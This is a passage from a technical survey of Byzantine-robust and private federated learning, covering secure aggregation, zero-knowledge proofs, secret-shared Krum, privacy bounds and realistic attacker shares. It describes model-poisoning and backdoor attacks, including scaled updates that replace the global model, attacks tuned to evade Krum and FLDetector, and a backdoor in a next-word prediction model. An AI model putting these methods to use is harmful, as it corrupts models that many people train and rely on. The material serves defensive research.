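Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 5, 8 and 6. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. The numbers are 37 for A and B, 62 for A and C, and 21 for B and C.

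| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 37 + 62 | 4 |
| B | 8 | − 37 + 21 | 92 |
| C | 6 | − 62 − 21 | 23 |

The messages add up to 119, or 19 modulo 100, which is 5 + 8 + 6. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so it reveals nothing about the update. For a real model, clients first round their parameters to integers, and the modulus is large enough for the sum to fit.

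If C's phone loses its connection before sending, the server is left with 4 + 92 = 96. The true sum for A and B is 13, and the other 83 comes from their masks with C. To prepare for this, each client splits the secret used to generate its masks into shares and gives one to every other client. If enough clients return their shares of C's secret, the server can reconstruct those masks and subtract them.

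Reconstructing C's masks could expose its update if C was only slow. Its message of 23 may arrive afterward, and the server could then compute 23 + 62 + 21 = 6 modulo 100, which is C's update. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every client add a second, private mask, which it also splits into shares. For each client, the server may request shares of either the pairwise masks or the private mask, and honest clients never release both.

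Each pair of clients agrees on a short seed, from which both generate the same mask, so they do not have to exchange long lists of random numbers. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol also protects honest clients from an adversary that controls up to a third of the devices and sees everything on the server.

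Dropouts create a lot of computation for the server. If 100 of 1,000 clients drop out, it has to regenerate 90,000 pairwise masks, each with one entry per model parameter. *LightSecAgg* (2021) reports that this work grows with the square of the number of clients and takes up most of the running time.

### Why the sum is not enough for a robust rule

In the earlier seven-worker example, five honest workers and two that each sent −20 produced a total of −35. Seven honest workers that each sent −5 would produce the same total. A robust rule must return a value near 1 in the first case and exactly −5 in the second, but a server that has only the total must return the same value in both. So no (f, κ)-robust rule with f ≥ 1 can run on the sum alone.

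The masks do not restrict a malicious client either. C can raise the sum by 30 by sending 53 instead of 23. The masks still cancel, the server gets 49, and 53 looks as random as 23. *SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the server may have no validation data for testing the resulting model.

Secure aggregation also hides the honest updates from the attacker, but the attacker can ignore them late in training, when they are small. To replace the current model x with its own model X, an attacker controlling one of n clients sends n(X − x). The average is then close to X − x, and the next model is close to X. Lycklama and colleagues planted backdoors this way in a single round. On handwritten digits, one of 30 clients multiplied its update by 30 and made the model classify 7s as 1s. On CIFAR-10, one of 40 clients multiplied its update by 100 and made the model classify green cars as birds.

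### Proving that an update is short

That attack needs a very long update, so a limit on length would stop it. The server cannot measure the length of a hidden update, and a malicious client would ignore the limit, so in RoFL each client sends a zero-knowledge proof that its update is within the limit.

The client first sends a commitment to each parameter w, masked by a random number r:

gʷ · hʳ

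Here g and h are public elements of a group in which nobody can feasibly work out an exponent from the result. The commitment hides w, and the client cannot later claim a different value. Multiplying two clients' commitments adds their exponents, so the server can multiply all the commitments and remove the combined mask to get g raised to the sum of the parameters. The sum is small enough for the server to find by searching.

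Each client also proves that every committed parameter lies in a permitted range. To limit the update's Euclidean length, it commits to the squares of the parameters and proves that their sum is small. It still needs the range proofs because modular arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 100, for example, a parameter of 10 has a square of 0 and would appear to add nothing to the length.

The server can set the limit by asking clients for the lengths of their updates and multiplying the median by 1.5. False reports cannot move the median far while most clients are honest, so clients don't need to prove that their reports are true. The reports reveal the length of each client's update, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a marginal loss of privacy.

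For 262,000 parameters, a powerful machine took 157 seconds to create the proof of length, and a weaker one took 514. Each client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times the size of the unprotected update, and the server needed about 20 seconds per client to check the proofs.

When the limit applies to each parameter separately, the server can wait for the commitments and then ask for proofs on only a random sample of parameters. If 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has a one in 100 million chance of missing all of them. This reduced the powerful machine's time from 154 seconds to 9. With sampling, training a CIFAR-10 network of 273,000 parameters took 348 minutes, compared with 57 for secure aggregation alone, and accuracy fell from 86% to 85%. Sampling does not work for a limit on the ordinary length, because a single oversized parameter can make the sum of squares wrap around.

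Proofs that bound the length of each update do not make averaging (f, κ)-robust, because attackers can still shift the average with short updates. Lycklama and colleagues found that an attacker who takes part in many rounds can still plant a backdoor for rare inputs.

### Letting the other clients check

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the server choose other tests, as long as each test applies to one update at a time and uses only public settings. The other clients use Shamir secret sharing to check the proof without seeing the update.

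To share the number 5, a client picks a random line that equals 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x, and gives four other clients one value each, 8, 11, 14 and 17, taken at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Any two of them can work out the line and recover 5, but one share alone reveals nothing if the arithmetic is modular. If the third client lies and reports 20, the other three points still fall on a line, so the false share can be identified and 5 can still be recovered. A curve of higher degree protects the number against more colluding clients. With m malicious clients and a curve of degree m, any m + 1 correct shares recover the number, and error correction works if more than 3m clients hold shares.

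Each client can also add the shares it holds of several updates to get a share of their sum. In EIFFeL, every client distributes shares of its update and of a proof that the update passes the test. The other clients use their shares to check the proof, add the shares of only the valid updates, and send the results to the server, which recovers the sum.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues stress that EIFFeL removes bad updates instead of only detecting them. If the server had to abandon the round whenever it found a bad update, a single attacker could stop training. RoFL discards an update whose length proof fails, but it abandons the round if the clients' masks do not match. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, EIFFeL trained an MNIST model to the same accuracy as training without an attack, with each round taking 2.4 seconds.

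The test is public, so attackers can check in advance whether an update will pass. Krum does not fit this design because each update's score depends on the other clients' updates.

### Krum on secret shares

BREA, published by So, Güler and Avestimehr in 2020, runs Multi-Krum by having clients compute distances on shares of the updates. Suppose one client shares its update, 5, with the line 5 + 3x and another shares its update, 8, with the line 8 + x. The client at x = 1 holds 8 and 9 and computes (8 − 9)² = 1. The clients at x = 2 and x = 3 get 1 and 9. These three results lie on the curve 9 − 12x + 4x², whose value at x = 0 is 9, the squared distance between 5 and 8. The server can recover this distance from the results without learning either update, but it needs three shares instead of two because squaring raised the degree of the curve.

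BREA lets the server see the distance between every pair of updates, and these distances can show which clients have similar data. It uses Multi-Krum because Krum would return one client's update in full.

Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, add nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with a combination of its n − f nearest ones. The difficulty is that the server should not see these combinations and the clients should not learn who their neighbours are. The protocol works as follows:

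1. The server recovers the distances from the clients' shares and finds each client's nearest neighbours.
2. The clients add a common random vector, unknown to the server, to their shares.
3. The server retrieves the sum of a client's neighbours by private information retrieval, which hides from the clients which updates it has requested. The random vector hides the sum from the server.
4. The server splits the hidden sum into new shares, from which the clients remove the random vector.
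5. The clients compute distances between the mixed updates, and the server uses these to run Krum or Multi-Krum.

Krum is now safe to use because its output combines n − f clients.

To protect against up to z clients that pool what they know to spy on others, the protocol requires the number of clients, n, to exceed both 3f and 2(z + f), where f is the number of Byzantine clients. With 40 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, it protects against up to nine colluding clients. The server must not collude with any client, and the clients need a source of shared random numbers that the server cannot read.

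Egger and Bitar tested a linear classifier on MNIST with 40 clients, ten of them Byzantine. The clients held very different mixtures of digits. The table gives the highest accuracy reached during training, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | Small shifts | *Fall of Empires* attack | Reversed signs | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 74.0 | 23.5 | 45.5 | 62.1 |
| Krum with mixing | 86.9 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 89.7 |
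| Multi-Krum, as in BREA | 86.1 | 45.5 | 52.8 | 87.1 |
| Multi-Krum with mixing | 86.9 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 89.3 |

Mixing greatly improved Krum, but for Multi-Krum the gain was small against two of the four attacks.

Each client's communication grows with dn², compared with dn for BREA. Egger and Bitar give these orders of growth but no measured traffic. To reduce d, a client can replace its full gradient with estimates of the loss's slope along a few random directions that all clients know. In the MNIST test, accuracy stayed broadly similar when clients sent 64 of these estimates instead of 7,840 gradient values. Five estimates per round were enough to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, though training ran for 20,000 rounds.

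### Two servers that do not collude

Secret sharing takes much less work if two independent servers hold the shares. A client with an update of 5 could send 83, chosen at random, to one server and 22 to the other, since 83 + 22 is 5 modulo 100. Neither server can learn anything about the update from its own number alone. In 2020, He, Karimireddy and Jaggi proposed a protocol of this kind that can run distance-based rules such as Krum.

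Each server can subtract its shares of two updates to get a share of their difference. If these shares are a and b, the square of the difference is a² + 2ab + b². One server can compute a² alone and the other b², and they compute 2ab jointly by exchanging masked values. A malicious client cannot break the protocol with malformed shares, because any two numbers add up to some update, which Krum then scores like any other.

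Clients do little extra work and need not contact one another. However, at least one server still sees the distances, and two servers can read every update if they combine their shares. Finding a second operator is also hard. Lycklama and colleagues report, from discussions with companies in the field, that organisations have struggled to set up such arrangements even when an outside non-profit was to run the second server.

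### Sums over groups of clients

The server can also divide the clients into groups, run secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SHARE that does this with random groups. SHARE resembles bucketing, but its groups also protect privacy.

Larger groups hide each client better but, as with median of means, tolerate fewer attackers. The table shows the trade-off for 100 clients.

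| Clients per group | Number of groups | Attackers tolerated in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 49 |
| 5 | 20 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 |

This needs no new cryptography, and each client shares masks with only a few others. But if four members of a group of five tell the server their updates, the server can subtract them from the group's sum and learn the fifth member's update.

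### A median by counting

Touat and colleagues remove the server. Their protocol, Giskard, finds the median of each coordinate through repeated yes-or-no votes. In each round, all participants vote on whether their value is at most p. If more than half vote yes, the median is at most p, so the next p is lower. Otherwise, the next p is higher.

Suppose the five honest workers from the earlier example hold 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.35, two Byzantine workers always answer yes, and the search starts with the range from −2 to 2.

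| p | Yes answers out of 7 | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | 3 | 0.875 to 1 |
| 0.9375 | 4 | 0.875 to 0.9375 |

The midpoint, 0.906, is close to the true median of 0.9. Participants make the comparisons on their own machines and share only a 1 or a 0, so the cryptographic steps are mostly addition. Small random committees collect the shares and pass partial counts up a tree. A committee checks each answer b by computing b(1 − b), which is zero only when b is 0 or 1. Without this check, an attacker could cast 1,000 votes with a single answer. The committees work only if fewer than a quarter of all participants are Byzantine.

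Sharing the work among many committees reduces the load on the busiest participant in large networks. With a million participants, 1% of them Byzantine, that participant handles 722 times less data than if a single committee did everything. But with 10% Byzantine, Touat and colleagues calculate that the busiest participant still sends and receives 392 GB in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. These figures come from a cost model, not a running network, and cover the median of one coordinate in one round. Communication grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so Giskard is far from practical for neural networks.

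Like the median, it is also less robust when honest participants' data differ. In unencrypted tests on MNIST with 25 attackers among 100 participants, peak accuracy under the *Fall of Empires* attack was 96% when the data differed moderately and 18% when they differed extremely.

### Privacy noise and the attackers it hides

Even an exact sum can reveal something about one person, for example if only one client has ever typed a certain word. User-level differential privacy limits this. It requires that replacing all of one client's data change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. The usual method limits the length of each update and adds enough random noise to hide any one client's contribution.

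If clients add the noise themselves, honest updates lie further apart and malicious ones are harder to detect. Attackers can leave the noise out of their own updates. In the seven-worker example, the honest variance is 0.045. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each update raises the expected variance to more than 0.8, about 19 times as much, and the squared error that a robust rule permits grows with it.

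Adding the noise after aggregation avoids this, but then the participants must either trust someone to add it or generate it jointly, as Giskard's committees do. Touat and colleagues simulated both approaches on handwritten characters with 11,850 participants, 24% of them Byzantine. Under the *Fall of Empires* attack with ε = 100, which is an extremely weak privacy guarantee, accuracy was 63% with Giskard and 10% when participants added noise before the median was taken.

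Each count that Giskard publishes also uses up some of the privacy budget. For a model with 10,000 parameters, trained for 100 rounds with ten counts per parameter in each round, the formula of Touat and colleagues gives a guarantee of roughly ε = 7.8 with δ = 10⁻⁵ if the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of about 2,200 votes. That much noise would hide the votes of 1,000 participants but is only 0.2% of a million.

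### The price of having both

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, prove a lower bound on the error of any training method that provides both protections. For some training problem, the expected squared gradient at the final model is at least of order

(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · d · G² · log(1/δ) / (ε² · (n − f)²)

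where G measures the differences between honest clients' gradients, as before. The proof assumes f < n/2 and ε < 1.

The first term comes from the attackers alone, and it has the same order as the bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for honest workers that hold different data. Adding clients does not reduce this term if the Byzantine share stays the same.

The second term comes mainly from the noise added for privacy. It grows with d because noise must be added to every parameter, and with 1/ε² because a stricter guarantee needs more noise. It shrinks with the square of the number of honest clients, since each one then has less influence on the average. With ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁶, a million parameters and 10% attackers, this term is about 0.75G² for 10,000 clients and 0.0075G² for 100,000, ignoring constants. The first term is 0.1G² in both cases. The privacy term can therefore be small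 for a large network of phones, but not for a few hospitals.

The factor 1 + f/n is the extra penalty for combining the two, and it is always below 1.5. Using n − f instead of n raises the privacy term by less than a factor of four. A bound that ignores constants does not show either effect, so in order of magnitude the combined penalty is the sum of the two separate penalties.

Both terms contain G², because attackers imitate the differences between clients and privacy requires concealing them. The number of examples per client, m, does not appear because, in the worst case, a client's examples are all copies of one record, and more copies do not help.

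Xiang and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the bound for strongly convex losses. A robust rule can be hard to combine with noise, because one client's data may change the rule's output much more than it would change an average. The algorithm mixes each client's message with the previous round's published result before aggregating, which reduces the influence of any one client, so less noise is needed. But it relies on a trusted server that reads every update, so it protects clients from one another and from outsiders, but not from the server.

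## How robust aggregation fares at realistic scale

Researchers usually test robust aggregation rules on 10 to 100 workers and make up to half of them Byzantine. Real deployments may range from a group of four hospitals to a phone keyboard with a billion clients. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about how well federated learning withstands attacks, largely because they assumed very different shares of compromised clients.

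### Attacks built for a particular rule

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) designed attacks against Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. In each round, the attacker estimates whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, then pushes it the other way as far as the aggregation rule allows.

Against the trimmed mean and the median, the compromised workers send values just beyond the most extreme honest value. In the seven-worker example, where the honest values run from 0.7 to 1.35, any two values below 0.7 lower the trimmed mean to 0.867, its minimum. Krum returns a single update, so the attacker has to make it select a false one. The compromised workers all send nearly the same vector, so each has close neighbours. The attacker starts with a large step against the direction of training and halves it until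 Krum would select the resulting vector.

An attacker that cannot see the honest workers' updates can use what its own workers would honestly have sent to estimate which way each parameter would move. In one test with 100 workers, the estimate was right for 76% of the parameters.

The main tests used 100 workers, 20 of them compromised, and every worker took part in every round. The table shows the percentage of predictions the neural networks got wrong when the attacker knew the aggregation rule but not the honest workers' updates.

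| Data | Krum, no attack | Krum, attacked | Trimmed mean, no attack | Trimmed mean, attacked | Median, no attack | Median, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 11 | 75 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 28 |
| Pictures of clothing | 16 | 90 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Images of cancer tissue | 29 | 73 | 17 | 69 | 17 | 57 |
| Breast cancer measurements | 3 | 17 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 17 |

Cruder attacks did far less damage. With false labels, for example, Krum's error on the digits was 10%, slightly lower than without an attack. The results are consistent with the proofs for these rules, because the proven error rates leave out constants. Fang and colleagues point out that a constant can make a large difference to a real model's accuracy.

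Attacks do more damage when the attacker knows the aggregation rule. With a simpler model trained on the digits, the attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, and the attack designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%. A small trusted dataset helped in some cases. With 100 clean examples, the server could drop the updates that most increased the loss, which lowered the trimmed mean's error from 23% to its normal 12%, but Krum's only from 72% to 58%.

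On MNIST, the attacks became effective only when more than about 10% to 15% of the workers were compromised.

### How many phones an attacker can control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that an attacker is unlikely to control such a share of a large phone network. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 20% would be 200 million phones. An attacker could take over other people's phones with malicious software, or buy phones for about $25 each and bypass their security. Buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and buying 10% would cost $2.5 billion. With either method, the attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app.

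They consider two kinds of attack realistic:

- In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples on a phone once, before training starts, but leaves the training program alone. It does not see the model. They assume it can reach up to 0.1% of clients.
- In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the phone, sees the current model whenever the server selects that phone, and sends any update it likes. Because this is harder, they assume a limit of 0.01%.

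These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such a network. The limits may be too low for smaller systems. In an app with 10,000 users, an attacker could control 10% of the clients by adding 1,111 phones of its own, at a cost of about $28,000.

### What sampling changes

A phone network selects only a few clients per round. If a share p of all clients is compromised and the server selects s clients at random, the chance that a round includes at least one compromised client is about

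1 − (1 − p)ˢ

In their largest test, Shejwalkar and colleagues selected 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. The formula gives the following results for that setting.

| Compromised clients | Share | Chance that a round includes one | Expected number of such rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 0.01% | 0.4% | 2 |
| 34 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 24 |
| 340 | 1% | 39% | about 200 |
| 6,800 | 20% | almost 100% | 500 |

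With 34 compromised clients, the chance that any of the 500 rounds includes more than two of them is about 1%. A robust rule that tolerates two per round would therefore almost always be enough.

Plain averaging is different, because one compromised client in one round can ruin the model. With three compromised clients, the server has an 89% chance of selecting at least one during training, on average after about 230 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless report that averaging held up well. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent.

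| Data | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The figures call for caution because another part of the paper gives different losses for the handwritten characters, with about 5 points from data poisoning instead of 2, and about 2 from model poisoning instead of 10. Also, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the CIFAR-10 figure cannot describe a fixed group of compromised phones.

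More importantly, each reported accuracy is the highest the model reached in any round. If an attacker destroys the model in round 230, the reported accuracy is still that of the best model before then. An operator could match that accuracy only by testing the model regularly and reverting to an earlier version after an attack. Selecting more clients also removes much of the protection. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* puts the number selected per round as high as 5,000. Even with 0.01% of clients compromised, 39% of such rounds would include an attacker. The paper that reports these accuracies also finds that model poisoning does more damage to averaging when the server selects more clients.

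### Limiting the length of updates

The stronger evidence in *Back to the Drawing Board* concerns norm-bounding, which Sun, Kairouz and colleagues studied in 2019 as a defence against backdoors. The server sets a maximum length τ, shortens any longer update to τ without changing its direction, and then averages the updates. Norm-bounding is similar to centered clipping, but it measures each update's length from zero instead of from the previous aggregate.

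In the seven-worker example with τ = 1, the honest values become 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, and both false values become −1. The average is 0.37, whether the attackers sent −20 or −200. This is far from the honest mean of 1.0 because two attackers in seven are a large share. With 998 honest workers in the same mix of values and still two attackers, the average would be 0.92.

Each attacker can contribute at most τ/n, so the damage depends on the attackers' share of the clients. Suppose the honest updates partly cancel, so their mean has length 0.1τ. If 20% of the clients send updates of length τ in the opposite direction, they contribute 0.2τ against the honest clients' 0.08τ, and the model moves backwards. If 0.1% do so, they reduce progress by only about 1%.

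At the shares of compromised clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point with norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. With 1% of clients compromised, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. When they ran model poisoning for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% compromised, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm-bounding lost less than five points. With 10% compromised, the trimmed mean did worse than norm-bounding on the handwritten characters.

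Norm-bounding also does little harm when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, it matched averaging's 86.6% accuracy, while Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. Norm-bounding takes about as much computation as averaging, whereas Multi-Krum would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round of 5,000 clients. But if secure aggregation hides the updates, the server needs proofs of their length.

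Limiting the number of examples per client further protects against data poisoning. Some of the strongest poisoning tests gave each compromised client 20,000 false examples, while an honest client had about 20. The training program on the phone can enforce this limit if the attacker controls only the data, not the program.

According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, deployed federated systems used only averaging for aggregation as of 2022. They cite documents from Google, Apple, IBM and the Chinese bank WeBank. The two public training runs described earlier, Agora and Covenant-72B, also used averaging.

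### Fake clients

The two studies disagree more about who can join training than about the aggregation rules. Fang and colleagues note that an attacker can register fake devices, so it may control a large share of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the operator keeps fake clients out, and argue that an operator that cannot do this should fix that problem before using federated learning.

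If the server accepts any registered account, an attacker can add fake clients without buying a phone for each one. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. With K fake clients and N real ones, the attacker's share is K/(N + K), which approaches 100% as K grows, so no fixed bound on f is safe. Limiting each update to length τ does not help either, because each extra client may add another update of that length.

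Random selection makes this worse when the share of fake clients is close to what the rule tolerates. Suppose 10% of clients are fake and the server selects 50 per round. On average, five of those selected are fake, but in about 1% of rounds more than ten are. A rule set to tolerate ten would therefore lose its guarantee about five times in 500 rounds. If 20% of clients were fake, the rule would lose its guarantee in 42% of rounds.

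Phone makers offer ways to check that an app is running on a genuine, unmodified device. These checks make fake clients more expensive to create but do not stop an attacker who has real phones. Hospitals are easier to identify, and a group of four hospitals would notice if 1,000 new members joined.

### Backdoors for rare inputs

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, but a backdoor can leave it almost unchanged. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, getting them all wrong raises the error rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

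The trigger can be a naturally occurring feature instead of an artificial mark. In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020), Bagdasaryan and colleagues used features such as a striped background behind a car. The attacker trains on both normal and backdoored examples, keeps the update from looking unusual, and enlarges it so that it survives the averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that this attack reached over 90% accuracy on the backdoor task in a next-word prediction model trained with plain averaging.

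*Attack of the Tails* (2020), by Hongyi Wang and colleagues, describes a backdoor attack that targets inputs unlike those most clients hold. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, simply changing the labels of such inputs can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences. The same method has little effect when the aim is to lower accuracy on all inputs.

An (f, κ)-robust rule keeps its output near the mean of the honest updates, and the training proofs show that the honest clients' average loss ends up with a small gradient. Neither guarantee covers inputs that no honest client has. If no honest client has pictures of cars in front of stripes, the honest loss hardly changes when the model mislabels them, so honest updates will not correct the mistake.

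Limiting the length of each update to τ slows this attack, but it can still succeed. With 0.1% of clients compromised and 50 selected per round, the attackers send about 25 updates in 500 rounds. Each moves the model by up to τ/50, so together they can move it by up to τ/2. Lycklama and colleagues found that repeated short updates can be enough when the attack targets rare inputs. An operator could test for known triggers, but the attacker chooses the trigger and can keep it secret.

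### Flaws in how researchers test defences

*Decoding FL Defenses*, a review of 50 papers on defences for federated learning, looks at how researchers choose their tests.

| Choice of test | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| MNIST as the only dataset | about 30% |
| Similar data at every client | about 50% |
| One gradient per client in each round, which trains slowly | about 40% |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise or false labels | about 40% |
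| A setting with many devices, few of them selected per round | 24% |
| Separate results for individual clients | 4% |

The review then repeats tests of three defences, mostly with 20% of clients malicious. Under the attack by Fang and colleagues, accuracy with the trimmed mean fell by less than one point on MNIST when clients trained for several steps per round. On CIFAR-10 it fell by as much as 50 points, so a test on MNIST alone would have made the rule look almost immune to the attack.

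The way researchers divide a dataset among clients also matters, because false updates are easier to hide when honest ones differ more. Fang and colleagues grouped clients and gave those in each group a similar mixture of classes. Another common method, which the review finds closer to real federated data, draws a separate random mixture for each client. On pictures of clothing, with the most uneven divisions, the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack was 75% with the grouped method and 59% with separate mixtures.

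FLDetector, the second defence, predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients whose updates do not match the predictions. It found every malicious client on MNIST and the clothing pictures but none on a set of handwritten characters from many writers. The reviewers then designed an attack that keeps false updates close to the predictions. When clients trained for several steps per round, FLDetector missed every malicious client on three datasets and two thirds of them on CIFAR-10.

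FedRecover, the third, is meant to repair a model after an attack. The server keeps all past updates and uses them to estimate what training would have produced without the malicious clients. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 80% after the attack to 91%, compared with 92% without an attack. It fell 11 points short of the accuracy without an attack on the handwritten characters and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. In one test on the characters, FedRecover reached 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch with the honest clients reached 80% with the same amount of communication. Neither FedRecover nor FLDetector suits phones that take part only once or twice, because both need a record of each client.

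*Decoding FL Defenses* also supports the view that scale reduces the danger. On a dataset from the website Stack Overflow with about 300,000 clients, the attack by Fang and colleagues had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. However, that attack keeps its updates small enough to get past a robust rule, and an attacker that knew the server used plain averaging could send far larger ones. The review recommends testing each defence against attacks designed for it.

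ByzFL, a library by González and colleagues, and Blades, a benchmark suite from 2024, make it easier to compare aggregation rules by letting researchers run the same attacks against many of them. But Malkani (2026) notes in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* that suites such as Blades divide standard datasets artificially, whereas real hospitals differ greatly in size and in the patients they treat.

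### When only a few hospitals take part

One hospital in a group of four is 25% of the members, well above the share at which the attacks by Fang and colleagues became effective. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely among organisations, since contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. But a hospital can send false updates by accident, for instance if its scanner is badly calibrated or it matches its labels incorrectly to everyone else's.

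Small groups cannot use some rules. To tolerate f Byzantine members, the original Krum needs at least 2f + 3 members and Bulyan at least 4f + 3. The table shows which rules remain usable.

| Members | To tolerate one Byzantine member | To tolerate two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | Median and geometric median; the trimmed mean equals the median | No rule |
| 5 or 6 | The same rules, with a separate trimmed mean, and Krum | Median and geometric median; the trimmed mean equals the median |
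| 7 | All of these, and Bulyan | Median, geometric median, trimmed mean and Krum |

With three members and f = 1, Krum would score each update against n − f − 2 = 0 neighbours, so every update would score zero. The adapted Krum by Allouah and colleagues can run with three members, but its proven κ is then 12. Centered clipping can run in any of these groups, but its proof holds only if at most a tenth of the members are Byzantine, so it does not apply to groups of fewer than ten.

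Malkani tested the rules on three medical datasets split by source: heart patients from four hospitals, breast cancer patients from six regions, and photographs of skin lesions from six centres. Each hospital, region or centre took a turn as the attacker.

In the skin dataset, one of the six centres held 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median sorts the values and returns the one at which the running total of weight passes one half. If one centre has more than half the weight, the total always passes one half at that centre's value, so the output is exactly that centre's update, and a Byzantine centre in that position controls the model completely.

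When a large hospital attacks, the group also loses that hospital's honest data. To separate the effect of the missing data from that of the attack, Malkani repeated the training without the hospital. The table shows the results when the largest skin centre attacked. Accuracy is the average over lesion types, and losses are in percentage points.

| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Lost with the centre's data | Lost to the attack |
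|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 49.6 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Average weighted by size | 54.8 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median | 44.3 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Weighted median | 48.9 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Centered clipping | 49.4 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Weighted centered clipping | 54.6 | 15.6 | 16.1 |
| Trimmed mean, weighted after trimming | 48.8 | 12.1 | 3.0 |

With the unweighted robust rules, most of the loss came from the missing data, which no aggregation rule can replace. Weighting centres by size improved accuracy when all centres were honest but made an attack by the largest centre much more harmful. Applying the weights only after trimming largely avoided this.

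On the heart data, robust rules offered little benefit. With one of the four hospitals attacking, accuracy averaged 64% to 65% with the unweighted robust rules and 64.3% with a plain average. But most of the attacks used updates of roughly normal size, and a much larger update would have ruined the plain average. The study is a single-author preprint. It used simple models, so larger networks may behave differently. It also assumed that hospitals report their true number of patients. A small hospital that overstated its number could gain the same control as the large skin centre.

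### Guessing the number of attackers

Many aggregation rules need the operator to supply a guess, f̂, of the number of Byzantine clients, f. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses what happens when that guess is wrong.

If the guess f̂ is too low, a trimmed mean can retain false values, and its error may be unbounded. Chen and colleagues prove that, with some robust rules, training can then diverge even on an easy problem. The median and the geometric median do not use f̂, so a wrong guess cannot affect them.

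If the guess is too high, the rule discards more honest information than necessary. Suppose that n − f̂ clients send 0 and the other f̂ send 1. A rule built to tolerate f̂ attackers has to return 0, as in the earlier argument for the floor under κ. But if only f clients are Byzantine, the honest group may include every client that sent 1. Its mean is then p = f̂/(n − f) and its variance is p(1 − p). The squared error divided by the variance is p/(1 − p), which gives

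κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

With 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, the lower bound is 0.125 when the estimate of the number of Byzantine clients is correct, 0.29 when the estimate is 20, and 1.2 when it is 49. Chen and colleagues show that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor of this bound, though the constant is large, at 84.

They tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The attackers sent random vectors. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

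| Guess f̂ | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

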